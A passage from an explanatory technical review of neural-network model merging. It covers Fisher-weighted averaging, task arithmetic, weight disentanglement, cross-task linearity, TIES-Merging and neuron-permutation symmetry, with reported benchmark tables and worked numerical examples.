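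### What disconnects the joint solution

In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the conditions one at a time to see when the low line to the joint solution disappears.

- Different start: They trained the joint solution from other random weights. On CIFAR-100, a high wall then separated it from the first solution. They note that on MNIST the connection survives a different start.
- Missing classes: Task 1 was MNIST and task 2 Fashion-MNIST. During joint training they left out the task 1 images of some randomly chosen digits. Leaving out two of the ten was enough to raise the loss on task 1 along the line from the first solution.
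- Corrupted labels: They gave random labels to a share of the task 2 images. The more labels they changed, the less connected the joint solution was to the task 2 solution.
- Noisy images: Adding random noise to the task 2 images had the same effect, and it grew with the amount of noise.

The missing-class result is almost true by definition, and Mirzadeh and colleagues call it a trivial case. A network that never sees certain digits while it learns task 2 will forget them, so its weights no longer solve all of task 1. The result does show that a small difference between objectives can be enough to prevent connection. Mirzadeh and colleagues read the other two tests as evidence that connection depends on structure the tasks share, such as simple image features and consistent labels. But random labels and noise also make task 2 harder to learn, and Altıntaş and colleagues found larger barriers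 on harder data even between runs on one task. The failures could therefore come from the lack of shared structure or from the difficulty of task 2.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also turned the finding into a training method, MC-SGD. It keeps a few old examples and looks for weights w with low loss along two lines, one from the earlier solution and one from the new task's own solution:

minimize, averaged over α: L₁(ŵ₁ + α(w − ŵ₁)) + L₂(ŵ₂ + α(w − ŵ₂))

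where ŵ₁ and ŵ₂ are the two single-task solutions. Five evenly spaced values of α were enough. The table gives the average accuracy in percent after 20 tasks, with one stored example per class per task. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is an older method that estimates the curvature of the earlier tasks and penalizes changes to the weights they are sensitive to.

| Method | Rotated MNIST | Permuted MNIST | CIFAR-100 in parts |
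|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential training | 46.3 | 44.4 | 40.4 |
| EWC | 48.5 | 70.7 | 42.7 |
| MC-SGD | 82.3 | 85.3 | 63.3 |
| Joint training on all tasks | 89.8 | 89.5 | 68.8 |

Permuted MNIST shuffles the pixels of the digits in a different fixed order for each task. EWC barely helped on two of the three benchmarks. It uses a quadratic estimate of the old losses, while MC-SGD measures the loss itself at several points along each line, which may explain part of the gap between the two methods. MC-SGD also uses stored examples, unlike EWC.

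### Weighting the average by curvature

If each loss is a bowl, the joint optimum has a formula. Setting the slope of L_A + L_B to zero gives

w* = (H_A + H_B)⁻¹ (H_A a + H_B b)

This average gives each specialist the most weight in the directions where its own task is most sensitive. In the worked example, x becomes (10·1 + 0.1·0)/10.1 = 0.99, which matches the table.

A full Hessian is far too large to compute. For a model with eight billion weights it would have 64 billion billion entries. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, therefore kept one number per weight, the weight's Fisher information. To estimate it, one runs the network on an example, draws a label from the network's own predicted probabilities, and squares the gradient of that label's log-probability. The average over many examples shows how strongly the predictions react to a small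 change in the weight. Under some assumptions, the Fisher information equals the curvature of the loss at a minimum. Fisher merging then sets each weight j to

θⱼ = (λ₁F₁ⱼθ₁ⱼ + λ₂F₂ⱼθ₂ⱼ) / (λ₁F₁ⱼ + λ₂F₂ⱼ)

where F₁ⱼ and F₂ⱼ are the two networks' Fisher values for that weight, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the overall importance of each network. If all the Fisher values are equal, this is an ordinary weighted average. Matena and Raffel derive the formula from probability theory. They treat each trained network as the centre of a bell-shaped distribution over possible weights, narrow where the Fisher value is high, and choose the weights that are most probable under all the distributions together.

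The main test in "Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging" merged BERT models fine-tuned on RTE, a small dataset on whether one sentence follows from another, with models fine-tuned on other datasets. Merging with a model fine-tuned on MNLI, a much larger dataset for the same kind of judgement, worked best. Accuracy on RTE was 63.7% without merging, 72.2% with a plain average and 73.2% with Fisher merging. Fine-tuning on MNLI first and then on RTE gave 77.4%. Scores varied by four or five points between runs, so Fisher merging's one-point advantage over plain averaging is small. With models fine-tuned on other datasets, the two methods were usually within a point of each other.

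These tests measured performance only on the target task. The researchers also tuned λ on validation examples from that task, so the merge could give more weight to the target network whenever the partner helped little. The results show that curvature weighting can add useful knowledge to a specialist, but not that one network kept both skills.

Fisher merging takes more computation than averaging but much less than training. Matena and Raffel estimate that it took about a sixth of the computation of fine-tuning BERT on RTE, and 256 examples from each dataset were enough for 72.7% accuracy. The need for data and gradients is a bigger obstacle. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, say this is why mergekit, a widely used merging library, doesn't offer Fisher merging. They propose reusing a running average of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already stores for each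 weight. Adam squares the average gradient of a batch, whereas the Fisher estimate averages the squared gradients of single examples. In six experiments covering five uses of the Fisher values, including merging, the substitute performed about as well. It is only available if whoever trained the network kept the optimizer's state.

Fisher merging also loses information because it keeps only one number per weight. Rotating the worked example by 45 degrees makes task A sensitive to the sum of the two weights and task B to their difference. The losses in the table stay the same, but both tasks now have a curvature of 5.05 for each weight. Fisher merging therefore returns the plain average, with its loss of 1.26, instead of the joint optimum.

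### Allowing for the pretrained weights

Fisher merging also ignores the fact that the specialists share a starting point. Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching*, began by asking how far a merged model is from the one that joint training would have produced. For two models trained with a simple penalty on large weights, and with the tasks weighted α₁ and α₂, the answer is exact:

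joint model − average = −α₁[∇L₁(joint) − ∇L₁(θ₁)] − α₂[∇L₂(joint) − ∇L₂(θ₂)]

where ∇L is the gradient. The average is accurate when each task's gradient is nearly the same at the joint model as at that task's specialist. The joint model is unknown, so Daheim and colleagues replaced each gradient difference with curvature times distance, which is the bowl approximation again. For models fine-tuned from shared weights θ₀, this gives

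merged = θ₀ + Σ αₜ (H₀ + Σ αₛHₛ)⁻¹ (H₀ + Hₜ)(θₜ − θ₀)

H₀ measures how strongly fine-tuning holds each weight near its pretrained value, and is estimated from the curvature of the pretraining loss. The formula reduces to adding the task vectors when the tasks' curvatures are zero, and to Fisher merging when H₀ is zero.

The experiment used RoBERTa models that classify reviews as positive or negative. One model was trained on IMDB film reviews, and copies of it were then fine-tuned on four other review datasets. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five datasets.

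| Method | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Joint training on all the data | 95.0 |
| Daheim and colleagues' formula | 94.5 |
| Scaled sum of task vectors, with the scale tuned on test data | 94.4 |
| Fisher merging | 94.3 |
| Plain average | 94.1 |
| Full sum of task vectors | 91.8 |

The full sum did worst because it makes the same change several times, as the bowl picture predicts for tasks that need similar changes. Plain averaging was within a point of joint training, so a better method had little room to improve. The formula's main advantage was that it didn't require tuning the scale. When the team added eight image-classification tasks to a pretrained vision model, the formula was only slightly better than the sum at its best scale, but it lost much less accuracy when the scale was too large.

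### The geometric account

Lu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging on Loss Landscape*, describe merging as a search for a centre. The ordinary average is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the specialists. Lu and colleagues measure the distance to each specialist with that task's curvature, so that a move in a flat direction counts as short. The centre is then

δ = (Σ λₜHₜ)⁻¹ (Σ λₜHₜδₜ)

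where δₜ is the task vector of task t, δ is the change to make to the pretrained weights, and the λₜ add up to 1. This is the joint-optimum formula again, for any number of tasks. Their useful addition is an expression for how much the curvature helps. Let H̄ and δ̄ be the weighted averages of the curvatures and task vectors. Using the formula instead of the plain average lowers the total squared distance by

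η = cᵀH̄⁻¹c, with c = Σ λₜ(Hₜ − H̄)(δₜ − δ̄)

In the worked example, η is 2.43, which is twice the difference between the average's loss of 1.26 and the optimum's 0.0495 because the squared distance leaves out the factor of ½ in the loss. If all tasks have the same curvature, η is zero and the plain average is optimal.

To avoid the weakness of one number per weight, Lu and colleagues work in a small set of directions taken from the task vectors:

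1. For each layer and task, find the strongest directions in the task vector. The main results use 32 per task.
2. Combine the directions from all the tasks and make them perpendicular to each other. With eight tasks this gives 256 directions per layer.
3. Estimate each task's curvature within these directions, as a 256 × 256 matrix that includes the interactions between them.
4. Solve the formula in this smaller space, rescale the result and add it to the pretrained weights.

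The method, called EpiMer, was tested on CLIP models of three sizes, each fine-tuned separately on eight image tasks, such as classifying car models, satellite images and traffic signs. TSV-M, an earlier method, uses the same directions but ignores curvature. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over the eight tasks.

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 90.9 | 92.9 | 94.3 |
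| Plain average | 65.3 | 71.0 | 79.1 |
| Fisher merging | 53.9 | 62.5 | 72.0 |
| TSV-M | 82.2 | 86.5 | 90.6 |
| EpiMer | 83.3 | 87.0 | 90.6 |

Most of the improvement over the plain average comes from choosing directions and rescaling, which TSV-M already does. Using curvature added 1.1 points on the smallest model, 0.5 on the next and 0.06 on the largest. Scores on the worst of the eight tasks rose by 0.8, 2.4 and 0.1 points, respectively. Estimating the curvature from 0.5% of the training data lowered scores by at most about 0.7 points.

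Fisher merging did worse than the plain average on all three models, although it had helped slightly in the earlier studies. The per-task accuracies in the supplement, *Model Merging on Loss Landscapes*, point to a possible reason. On ViT-B/32, Fisher merging beat the plain average on cars (75.1% against 57.5%), textures and scenes, the three tasks on which the specialists were least accurate. It did much worse on the other five, including handwritten digits (54.2% against 87.1%), where the specialist reached 99.7%. A specialist that is almost always right and confident has tiny gradients on its training data, so its Fisher values are also tiny and it has little influence on the merged model. Matena and Raffel tuned λ, the weight on each task, which can correct for this, while Lu and colleagues used the same λ for every task. Details of the calculation may also matter. The main paper and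 the supplement describe different ways of computing the Fisher values for this baseline, and Daheim and colleagues found that a small change in how they handled near-zero values could lower accuracy by several points.

Lu and colleagues found that the formula's exact solution changed the weights too little, so in EpiMer they multiplied it by the number of tasks and then by a tuned scale. The best scale was 1.0 on all three models, the largest value they tried, so the changes they used were eight times as large as the formula prescribes. In the worked example, multiplying the solution by the number of tasks would give (1.98, 1.98), where the loss on each task is 5, no better than the pretrained model. If the estimated quadratic bowls had matched the real losses, the extra factor would have done similar damage. It improved the results instead, so the gains are not good evidence that the quadratic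 approximation is accurate for these networks.

η did not predict the gains well either. On a given model, η grew with the number of directions, but ViT-L/14 had the largest η of the three models and gained the least from curvature. Lu and colleagues explain that TSV-M was already within 3.7 points of the specialists on ViT-L/14, leaving little to gain. The supplement gives a different reason, that the tasks' curvatures become more uniform in the larger model. That is hard to reconcile with a larger η.

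## Fine-tuning one pretrained network on different tasks

Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier between networks fine-tuned on photographs, clip art and quick drawings, but all of those networks learned the same 345 labels. Networks fine-tuned on different tasks usually have less in common, as when one classifies traffic signs and another classifies satellite images, with no shared images or labels. Starting from the same pretrained network still helps prevent a barrier between two such networks, but it helps less as the number of tasks grows.

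### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, merged specialists by adding up the changes that fine-tuning had made to each one:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained network on each task.
2. Subtract the pretrained weights from each copy to get its task vector.
3. Add the task vectors together.
4. Multiply the sum by a scaling coefficient λ.
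5. Add the result to the pretrained weights.

For T tasks with task vectors τ₁ to τ_T and pretrained weights θ₀, this gives

merged = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τ_T)

They tested it on CLIP with eight image tasks: car models, textures, scenes, traffic signs, handwritten digits, house numbers and two sets of satellite images. They froze CLIP's output heads during fine-tuning, so the merged network could use all eight heads unchanged. To put easy and hard tasks on one scale, they divided the merged network's accuracy on each task by the specialist's. If a specialist scores 80% and the merged network 76%, the normalized accuracy is 95%.

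Sums of two task vectors had an average normalized accuracy of 98.9%. The team then merged every subset of the eight tasks and tested each merged network on the tasks in its subset. The gap to the specialists grew with subset size, and the best network that combined all eight reached 91.2%. A single network trained jointly on all eight datasets reached 99.4%, so one network can do all eight tasks almost as well as the specialists, and most of the loss comes from the merging.

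Random seeds made little difference. The team fine-tuned five copies on handwritten digits and five on satellite images, and all 25 sums of one copy from each group had similar accuracy. The learning rate mattered more. As it rose, the sum lost accuracy faster than the individual fine-tuned models did, which fits the barriers that Wortsman and colleagues found between runs with high learning rates.

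### Adding is not the same as averaging

Ilharco and colleagues used one λ for all the task vectors. They tried 21 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and kept the one that worked best on held-out data. The best value varied a lot between experiments, though values from 0.3 to 0.5 were often close to the best. The theoretical analysis in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) allows a separate coefficient for each task, but trying every combination of the 21 values for eight tasks would mean testing 21⁸, or about 38 billion, merged networks.

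To see how this differs from averaging, write each task vector as the specialist's weights θₜ minus θ₀:

θ₀ + λ Σ τₜ = (1 − λT) θ₀ + λ Σ θₜ

At λ = 1/T the pretrained weights cancel, leaving the plain average of the specialists. For two tasks this happens at λ = 0.5, which is in the range that usually worked well, so adding two task vectors is often much the same as averaging two networks. For eight tasks it happens at λ = 0.125, and at λ = 0.4 the pretrained weights have a coefficient of −2.2. This puts the merged network well outside the region between the specialists, so a low loss everywhere in that region would not guarantee a low loss for the merged network.

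A larger λ helps because averaging shrinks each update too much. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks were typically close to perpendicular, except for related tasks such as the two satellite datasets. If eight task vectors are perpendicular and equally long, their average is only 0.35 times as long as one of them, and their sum is 2.8 times as long. At λ = 0.4 the combined update is 1.13 times as long, so the merged network is about as far from the pretrained weights as a specialist is. This may explain why such values often work, but the calculation ignores how the loss changes in each direction.

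Accuracy can depend more on λ than on the merging method. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) merged models fine-tuned on the same eight tasks, using ViT-B/32, the smallest of the three standard CLIP models. Task arithmetic scored 70.1% with λ tuned on held-out data and 60.4% with λ fixed at 0.4, while plain averaging scored 65.8%.

Adding task vectors is equivalent to joint training if each specialist takes a single step of gradient descent on all of its training data. With step size η, each task vector is −η∇Lₜ(θ₀), and their sum is −η∇(L₁ + … + L_T)(θ₀), which is one step of joint training on the summed losses. After the first step, the specialists are at different points, so their gradients no longer sum to the joint gradient. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), develops this gradient interpretation to explain both the success and the limits of task arithmetic.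 The interpretation also fits a result from Ilharco and colleagues, who added task vectors taken partway through fine-tuning on two image tasks. The sum's accuracy levelled off after a few hundred of the 2,000 steps.

### Weight disentanglement

For a sum to keep every skill, each task vector has to leave the network's behaviour on the other tasks alone. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, called this property weight disentanglement. Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network with weights θ on input x, and suppose that no input belongs to more than one task. The network is weight disentangled if

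f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) when x is an input of task t

and the output equals f(x; θ₀) when x belongs to none of the tasks. Here α₁ to α_T are the scaling coefficients. On a photograph of a car, for example, adding the satellite and traffic-sign vectors should change nothing that the car vector alone would have produced.

Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a task vector from the largest CLIP model, ViT-L/14, to make it forget the task. Averaged over the eight tasks, accuracy on the target task fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Random changes of the same size to each layer lowered accuracy on the target task only to 60.9%, so the effect depends on the direction of the task vector.

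Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how far a network is from the ideal with a disentanglement error. For two tasks it is

ξ(α₁, α₂) = (share of task 1 inputs whose predicted class changes when α₂τ₂ is added) + (share of task 2 inputs whose predicted class changes when α₁τ₁ is added)

The error for ViT-B/32 was measured on a 20 × 20 grid of coefficients from −3 to 3, using 2,048 test images per dataset. It was small close to the pretrained weights and grew once the coefficients exceeded 1, which agrees with the finding that the best λ is usually below 1.

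A merged network with a low error can still perform badly, because a low error only shows that the other vector did not change the specialist's answers, including the wrong ones. The definition also excludes tasks that share inputs, such as naming the object in a photograph and naming its style.

Disentanglement also describes successful task arithmetic more than it explains it. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues themselves note that it is equivalent to the property that makes task arithmetic work. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) makes this criticism and looks for a cause. It proves that a single property of a network is sufficient for disentanglement and also makes the network's weight vectors perpendicular to one another. That property is hard to enforce directly, so the paper's method, OrthoReg, encourages perpendicular weight vectors instead. This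 improved several kinds of task arithmetic in the paper's experiments.

### Fine-tuning a linearised network

An older explanation of task arithmetic was that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network behaves as a linear function of them. A linearised network is the straight-line approximation to a network at its pretrained weights:

f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. If the older explanation were right, an ordinary task vector would work about as well in f_lin as in f. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this on CLIP and found that single-task accuracy dropped significantly in f_lin, so fine-tuning uses the non-linear part of the network.

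The linearised networks were better disentangled, and a toy network with output v·u·x shows why. With pretrained weights u = v = 1, it outputs x. One task vector adds 0.5 to u and the other adds 0.5 to v, so either one alone gives 1.5x. Adding both gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25x, because the two changes multiply each other. The linearised network instead gives (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)x = 2x. Linearising removes the extra 0.25x, but each update still affects the output that the other is meant to set.

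The team then fine-tuned the linearised network itself, so that the task vectors suited it. The table gives the average accuracy (%) over the eight tasks after adding all the task vectors, with the normalized accuracy (%) in brackets.

| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 (76.5) | 75.5 (80.0) | 85.1 (88.8) |
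| Ordinary task vectors in the linearised network | 57.1 (81.9) | 65.0 (85.2) | 75.2 (90.0) |
| Fine-tuning in the linearised network | 76.5 (85.4) | 81.3 (86.0) | 88.5 (93.5) |

Moving ordinary task vectors into the linearized network raised normalized accuracy but lowered actual accuracy, because the specialists got worse. Fine-tuning in the linearized network recovered most of the specialists' accuracy and kept the disentanglement, so it did better on both measures. Accuracy rose by 5.1 points on the smallest model and 3.4 on the largest. Training the linearized network takes about twice the computation and memory of ordinary fine-tuning, and running it takes two or three times as long.

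Merging these networks can reduce accuracy even when there is no loss barrier between them. Apart from a final rescaling that doesn't affect which class scores highest, their scores are linear in the weights, so the loss is convex and has no barriers, as in logistic regression. The merged ViT-B/32 still lost almost 15% of its specialists' accuracy.

Linearity alone does not prevent one task's update from changing the network's outputs on another task's inputs. In f_lin, the task vector τ changes the output for x by τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀), and plain gradient descent builds τ from the gradients of the task's training examples. Two tasks' updates therefore interfere little if the gradients for one task's images are nearly perpendicular to those for the other's. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for evidence of this in ViT-B/32, with satellite images as the training task and cars as the control. The patterns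 that the linearised network used to represent the satellite task were much stronger on satellite images than on cars.

This separation seems to come from pretraining. When the same experiment started from random weights, the ViT-B/32 specialists reached 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks, but the network that combined all eight scored 5.5%, about the same as the 5.3% of an untrained network. Merging also failed with linearised fine-tuning, where the specialists reached 27.8% and the merged network 3.8%. All eight specialists had started from the same random weights, so a shared start without pretraining was not enough for merging to work.

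### Cross-task linearity

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, looked inside the network as well as at its output. Let f⁽ˡ⁾(θ) be the features at layer l, meaning the activations that the layer passes on. Two specialists i and j satisfy cross-task linearity if, at every layer and for every α between 0 and 1,

f⁽ˡ⁾(αθᵢ + (1 − α)θⱼ) ≈ α f⁽ˡ⁾(θᵢ) + (1 − α) f⁽ˡ⁾(θⱼ)

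In other words, averaging the weights has about the same effect as averaging the features.

The basic tests used small networks. In one, a fully connected network learned upright digits, and then four copies each learned digits at a different angle. In the other, a ResNet-18 learned five classes of CIFAR-100, and then each copy learned five different classes. For every pair of copies, the team compared the features of the interpolated network with the interpolation of the two copies' features. These pointed in almost the same direction at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and had about the same length at α = 0.5. The match was not trivial, because the two copies' own features usually differed clearly from each other. The same relation appeared in CLIP and T5 models fine-tuned on different tasks.

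Zhou and colleagues describe these specialists as connected in their features even though they are not connected in the loss. That sounds like a contradiction, but it depends on the definition. They require linearly connected networks to have nearly equal loss on the same dataset, which two specialists for different tasks do not. If cross-task linearity holds exactly for the output scores, then the convexity of cross-entropy rules out a barrier above the chord:

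L_A(midpoint) ≤ ½[L_A(specialist A) + L_A(specialist B)]

In the example from the first section, this would let the loss on task A rise from specialist A's 0.2 to as much as 1.3 at the midpoint. Cross-task linearity therefore guards against a true barrier but still allows a large drop in skill.

How much of a specialist's skill survives merging depends on the scores that are averaged. Suppose specialist A gives the right class of a task A image a score of 4 and the wrong class 0, while specialist B, which never trained on the task, gives them 0.5 and 1.5. The averages are 2.25 and 0.75, so the merged network still gives the right answer, although its loss on the image rises from 0.02 to 0.20. If B were confidently wrong, with scores of 0 and 6, the averages would be 2 and 3 and the answer would be wrong. Smaller errors can also add up when many specialists are merged. A's lead of 4 can outweigh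 three other specialists that each favour the wrong class by 1, but not seven. The other specialists are likely to favour the same wrong class, because on task A they may still share the pretrained network's mistakes.

In a related experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested whether averaged features can support both tasks. They added a different task vector to each of two copies of CLIP ViT-B/32, averaged the copies' features at the ninth block, and fed the result into the remaining layers of the pretrained network. This hybrid did well on both tasks, while a hybrid that received features from only one of the modified networks did well on only one.

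### Where cross-task linearity weakens

Pretraining had the clearest effect. Zhou and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18 for 0 to 20 epochs before ten epochs of fine-tuning, and the match between the features improved with more pretraining. The length of fine-tuning mattered less. The match was also better when the fine-tuning data resembled the pretraining data, but making the two fine-tuning tasks more similar to each other had little effect. On this evidence, the features of two fine-tuned networks can average well even when their tasks are unrelated, though both tasks should resemble the pretraining data.

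They also derived a bound for a network with a single output. At the midpoint, the difference between the output of the averaged network and the average of the two outputs is at most

⅛ λ_max ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖² + higher-order terms

where ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖ is the distance between the specialists and λ_max limits the curvature of the output. This has the same form as the estimate of ⅛ dᵀHd for a barrier, but it uses the curvature of the network's output instead of the curvature of the loss. The measured differences correlated strongly with the bound.

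Applying cross-task linearity to task arithmetic gives, for T tasks,

f(θ₀ + λ Σ τₜ) ≈ (1/T) Σ f(θ₀ + Tλτₜ)

With two tasks and λ = 0.4, each network on the right includes 0.8 of its task vector, so it lies between the pretrained network and the specialist. The relation held well when tested with two vectors at this λ. With eight tasks, each network on the right would include 3.2 times its task vector, far past anything that fine-tuning produced. The proof that connects cross-task linearity to weight disentanglement has the same limitation, because the range of coefficients it covers shrinks in proportion to 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of task vectors. It also assumes that the relation carries over from pairs of models to whole sets. The result is also weaker than disentanglement because it splits the output into one part per task but does not require each part to vanish on the other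 tasks' inputs.

### More tasks and smaller models

Yadav and colleagues merged different subsets of tasks and found that every method did worse as the number of tasks grew. With two tasks, task arithmetic kept almost all of the specialists' accuracy, while the plain average lost about 10%. The table shows their mean accuracy (%) for larger sets. The seven T5 tasks cover question answering, paraphrases, story endings and working out what a pronoun refers to. The team tuned the settings of task arithmetic and TIES on held-out data.

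| | T5-base, 7 tasks | T5-large, 7 tasks | ViT-B/32, 8 tasks | ViT-L/14, 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 82.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 94.2 |
| One network trained jointly | 83.6 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 |
| Plain average | 65.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 79.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.2 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 84.5 |
| TIES-Merging | 73.9 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 86.0 |

In every column, the jointly trained network is within two points of the specialists, so a joint solution exists, but none of the merging methods finds it. The best merge is 7.5 points below joint training on ViT-L/14 and 15.3 points below it on ViT-B/32.

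Among the CLIP models, the larger ones merge better. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues likewise found that larger CLIP models were more disentangled. Size did not help the T5 models. T5-large had better specialists than T5-base, but its plain average scored more than six points lower than T5-base's. That average was 29 points below the T5-large specialists, the largest drop in the table. Model size alone therefore does not reliably predict how well models merge, and the two T5 models may differ in how far fine-tuning moved their weights.

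### Conflicting changes and TIES-Merging

Yadav and colleagues blamed the decline on two kinds of interference. Fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights that hardly matter for the task, and averaging mixes them with the large changes that another task needs. Two tasks may also push the same weight in opposite directions. TIES-Merging deals with these in order:

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest changes, such as the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
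2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the remaining changes from all the tasks and take the sign of the total.
3. Merge: average only the non-zero changes that have the elected sign.
4. Multiply the result by λ and add it to the pretrained weights.

Here is an invented example with three tasks and four weights, in which trimming keeps the two largest changes of each task.

| Change to | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
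|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Task B | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Task C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Plain average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Plain sum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| TIES, before scaling | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.55 |

Averaging shrinks the change in weight 1 to a third of task A's 0.9, because tasks B and C barely changed that weight. TIES ignores their small changes and keeps 0.9. For weight 4, the changes left after trimming add up to 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7, so TIES chooses the positive sign and averages only 0.6 and 0.5.

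The sum also keeps the large changes, so it does well on weights that only one task needs. It overshoots when several tasks make the same change, as the quadratic example showed for two identical specialists. Without task B, the sum for weight 4 would be 1.1, almost twice what either of the other tasks needs, while TIES would still give 0.55. But the vote makes weight 4 worse for task B, which needs −0.4 and gets 0.55, further from its target than the plain average's 0.23.

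Yadav and colleagues found that models each fine-tuned on one of eleven tasks performed about as well after trimming all but the largest 20% of their parameter changes. Flipping the signs of the largest changes ruined performance, while flipping the signs of the smallest 70% or 80% had little effect. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) accordingly describes the small changes as noise that builds up during fine-tuning.

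Even so, TIES improves only modestly on task arithmetic in the earlier table, closing at most a quarter of the gap between task arithmetic and joint training. Removing any one step lowered accuracy on T5-base, from 74.5% to 73.0% without trimming, 73.1% without the vote, 72.6% when zeros counted in the average, and 72.0% without scaling, so no single step accounts for the gain.

Conflicting signs occurred between as few as two models and became more common as the number rose to eleven. They also appeared between models trained on the same task. Yadav and colleagues merged ten public BERT models that others had fine-tuned on RTE, a small inference dataset. Plain weight averaging gave 59.9% accuracy, ensembling the models' outputs gave 70.8%, and TIES gave 72.2%. Plain averaging may also have done poorly because of loss barriers like those Juneja and colleagues found between BERT runs, which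 a count of conflicting signs can't detect.

One experiment measured how much the choice of signs matters. The team fine-tuned T0-3B, a language model with about three billion weights, on eleven language tasks with (IA)³, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small vectors that rescale the activations. The specialists averaged 71.4% accuracy, a jointly trained version 73.1%, and TIES 66.4%. When the team replaced the vote with the signs from the jointly trained version, the merged network reached 72.0%, slightly better than the specialists. Most of the accuracy TIES lost therefore came from the signs it chose, not the magnitudes. Using the joint model's signs isn't a practical fix, since anyone who has that model doesn't need the merged one.

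### Language models

Pairs of fully fine-tuned language models gave similar results. Ilharco and colleagues downloaded six public T5 models trained for tasks that included classifying film reviews, answering questions and summarizing news. Sums of two task vectors kept 96.7% of the specialists' performance on average. Results varied more than on the image tasks, with some pairs beating the specialists and others doing clearly worse. The team suspected that the high learning rates used to train some of the models contributed to this.

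Accuracy losses were again larger with more tasks. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) repeats the test of adding all the task vectors on CLIP and T5 models. After ordinary fine-tuning, the merged T5 models kept 88.0%, 90.6% and 85.3% of their specialists' accuracy, and the merged CLIP models kept a similar share, from 76.9% to 90.1%.

Merging has since become common for larger language models, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* notes that merged models have reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. A high rank shows that a merged model beats its rivals on general tests, but not how far it falls short of each specialist on that specialist's own task. Crisostomi's thesis uses merging to transfer mathematical skill between languages in models based on Mistral, with an evolutionary search that tries many merges and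 keeps the best. It reduces the computation needed to evaluate the candidates by up to a factor of 50. Because such a search uses test questions to choose the merge, its results are better evidence of how the best available merge performs than of how a plain sum or average would.

Merging can also fail with a single task. Adding a fraction λ of one task vector to the base model gives a network on the line between the base and the specialist, and Wang found a steep rise in loss along that line for Qwen's Coder and Math models. Some values of λ would therefore produce a broken model. Measuring the loss along the line before merging would identify such specialists.

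## Networks with different starts: neuron order and shrinking activations

The specialists in the last section all came from one pretrained network. If two networks start from different random weights, averaging their weights usually produces a network that performs poorly, even when both trained on the same task with the same data. Neyshabur and colleagues, for example, found clear barriers between image classifiers trained from scratch. One cause is that the neurons in a layer have no fixed order, so two networks may learn much the same features but store them in different positions.

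### Swapping two neurons

Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and the output

v₁·max(0, u₁x) + v₂·max(0, u₂x)

| Network | u₁ | u₂ | v₁ | v₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | absolute value of x |
| Copy with the neurons swapped | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | absolute value of x |
| Average of the two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the original, the first neuron responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones. The copy has the same two neurons in the opposite order, so it computes the same function. When the two networks are averaged, the input weights cancel, so the output is 0 for every input.

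The same thing happens in larger networks. If W and b are the weights and biases that feed a layer, V the weights that lead out of it, and P a matrix that reorders its neurons, then replacing W with PW, b with Pb and V with VPᵀ leaves the network's function unchanged. A network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ possible neuron orderings. Random starting weights make every ordering equally likely, so two runs will almost never reach the same one.

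### The conjecture

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that neuron order accounts for essentially all the barriers between networks trained on the same task. They proposed that in wide enough networks of any architecture, almost all SGD solutions belong to a set where, for any two networks, reordering the neurons of one reduces the barrier between them to about zero. If so, the many separate basins are copies of a single basin with the neurons in a different order.

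They proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights. After a suitable reordering of the neurons, the difference between the averaged network's output and the average of the two outputs shrinks roughly like h^(−1/(2d+4)), where h is the width and d the number of inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so halving the difference would mean multiplying the width by 2¹⁵⁷². The theorem shows how width could help, but this rate is too slow to be informative about networks of realistic size.

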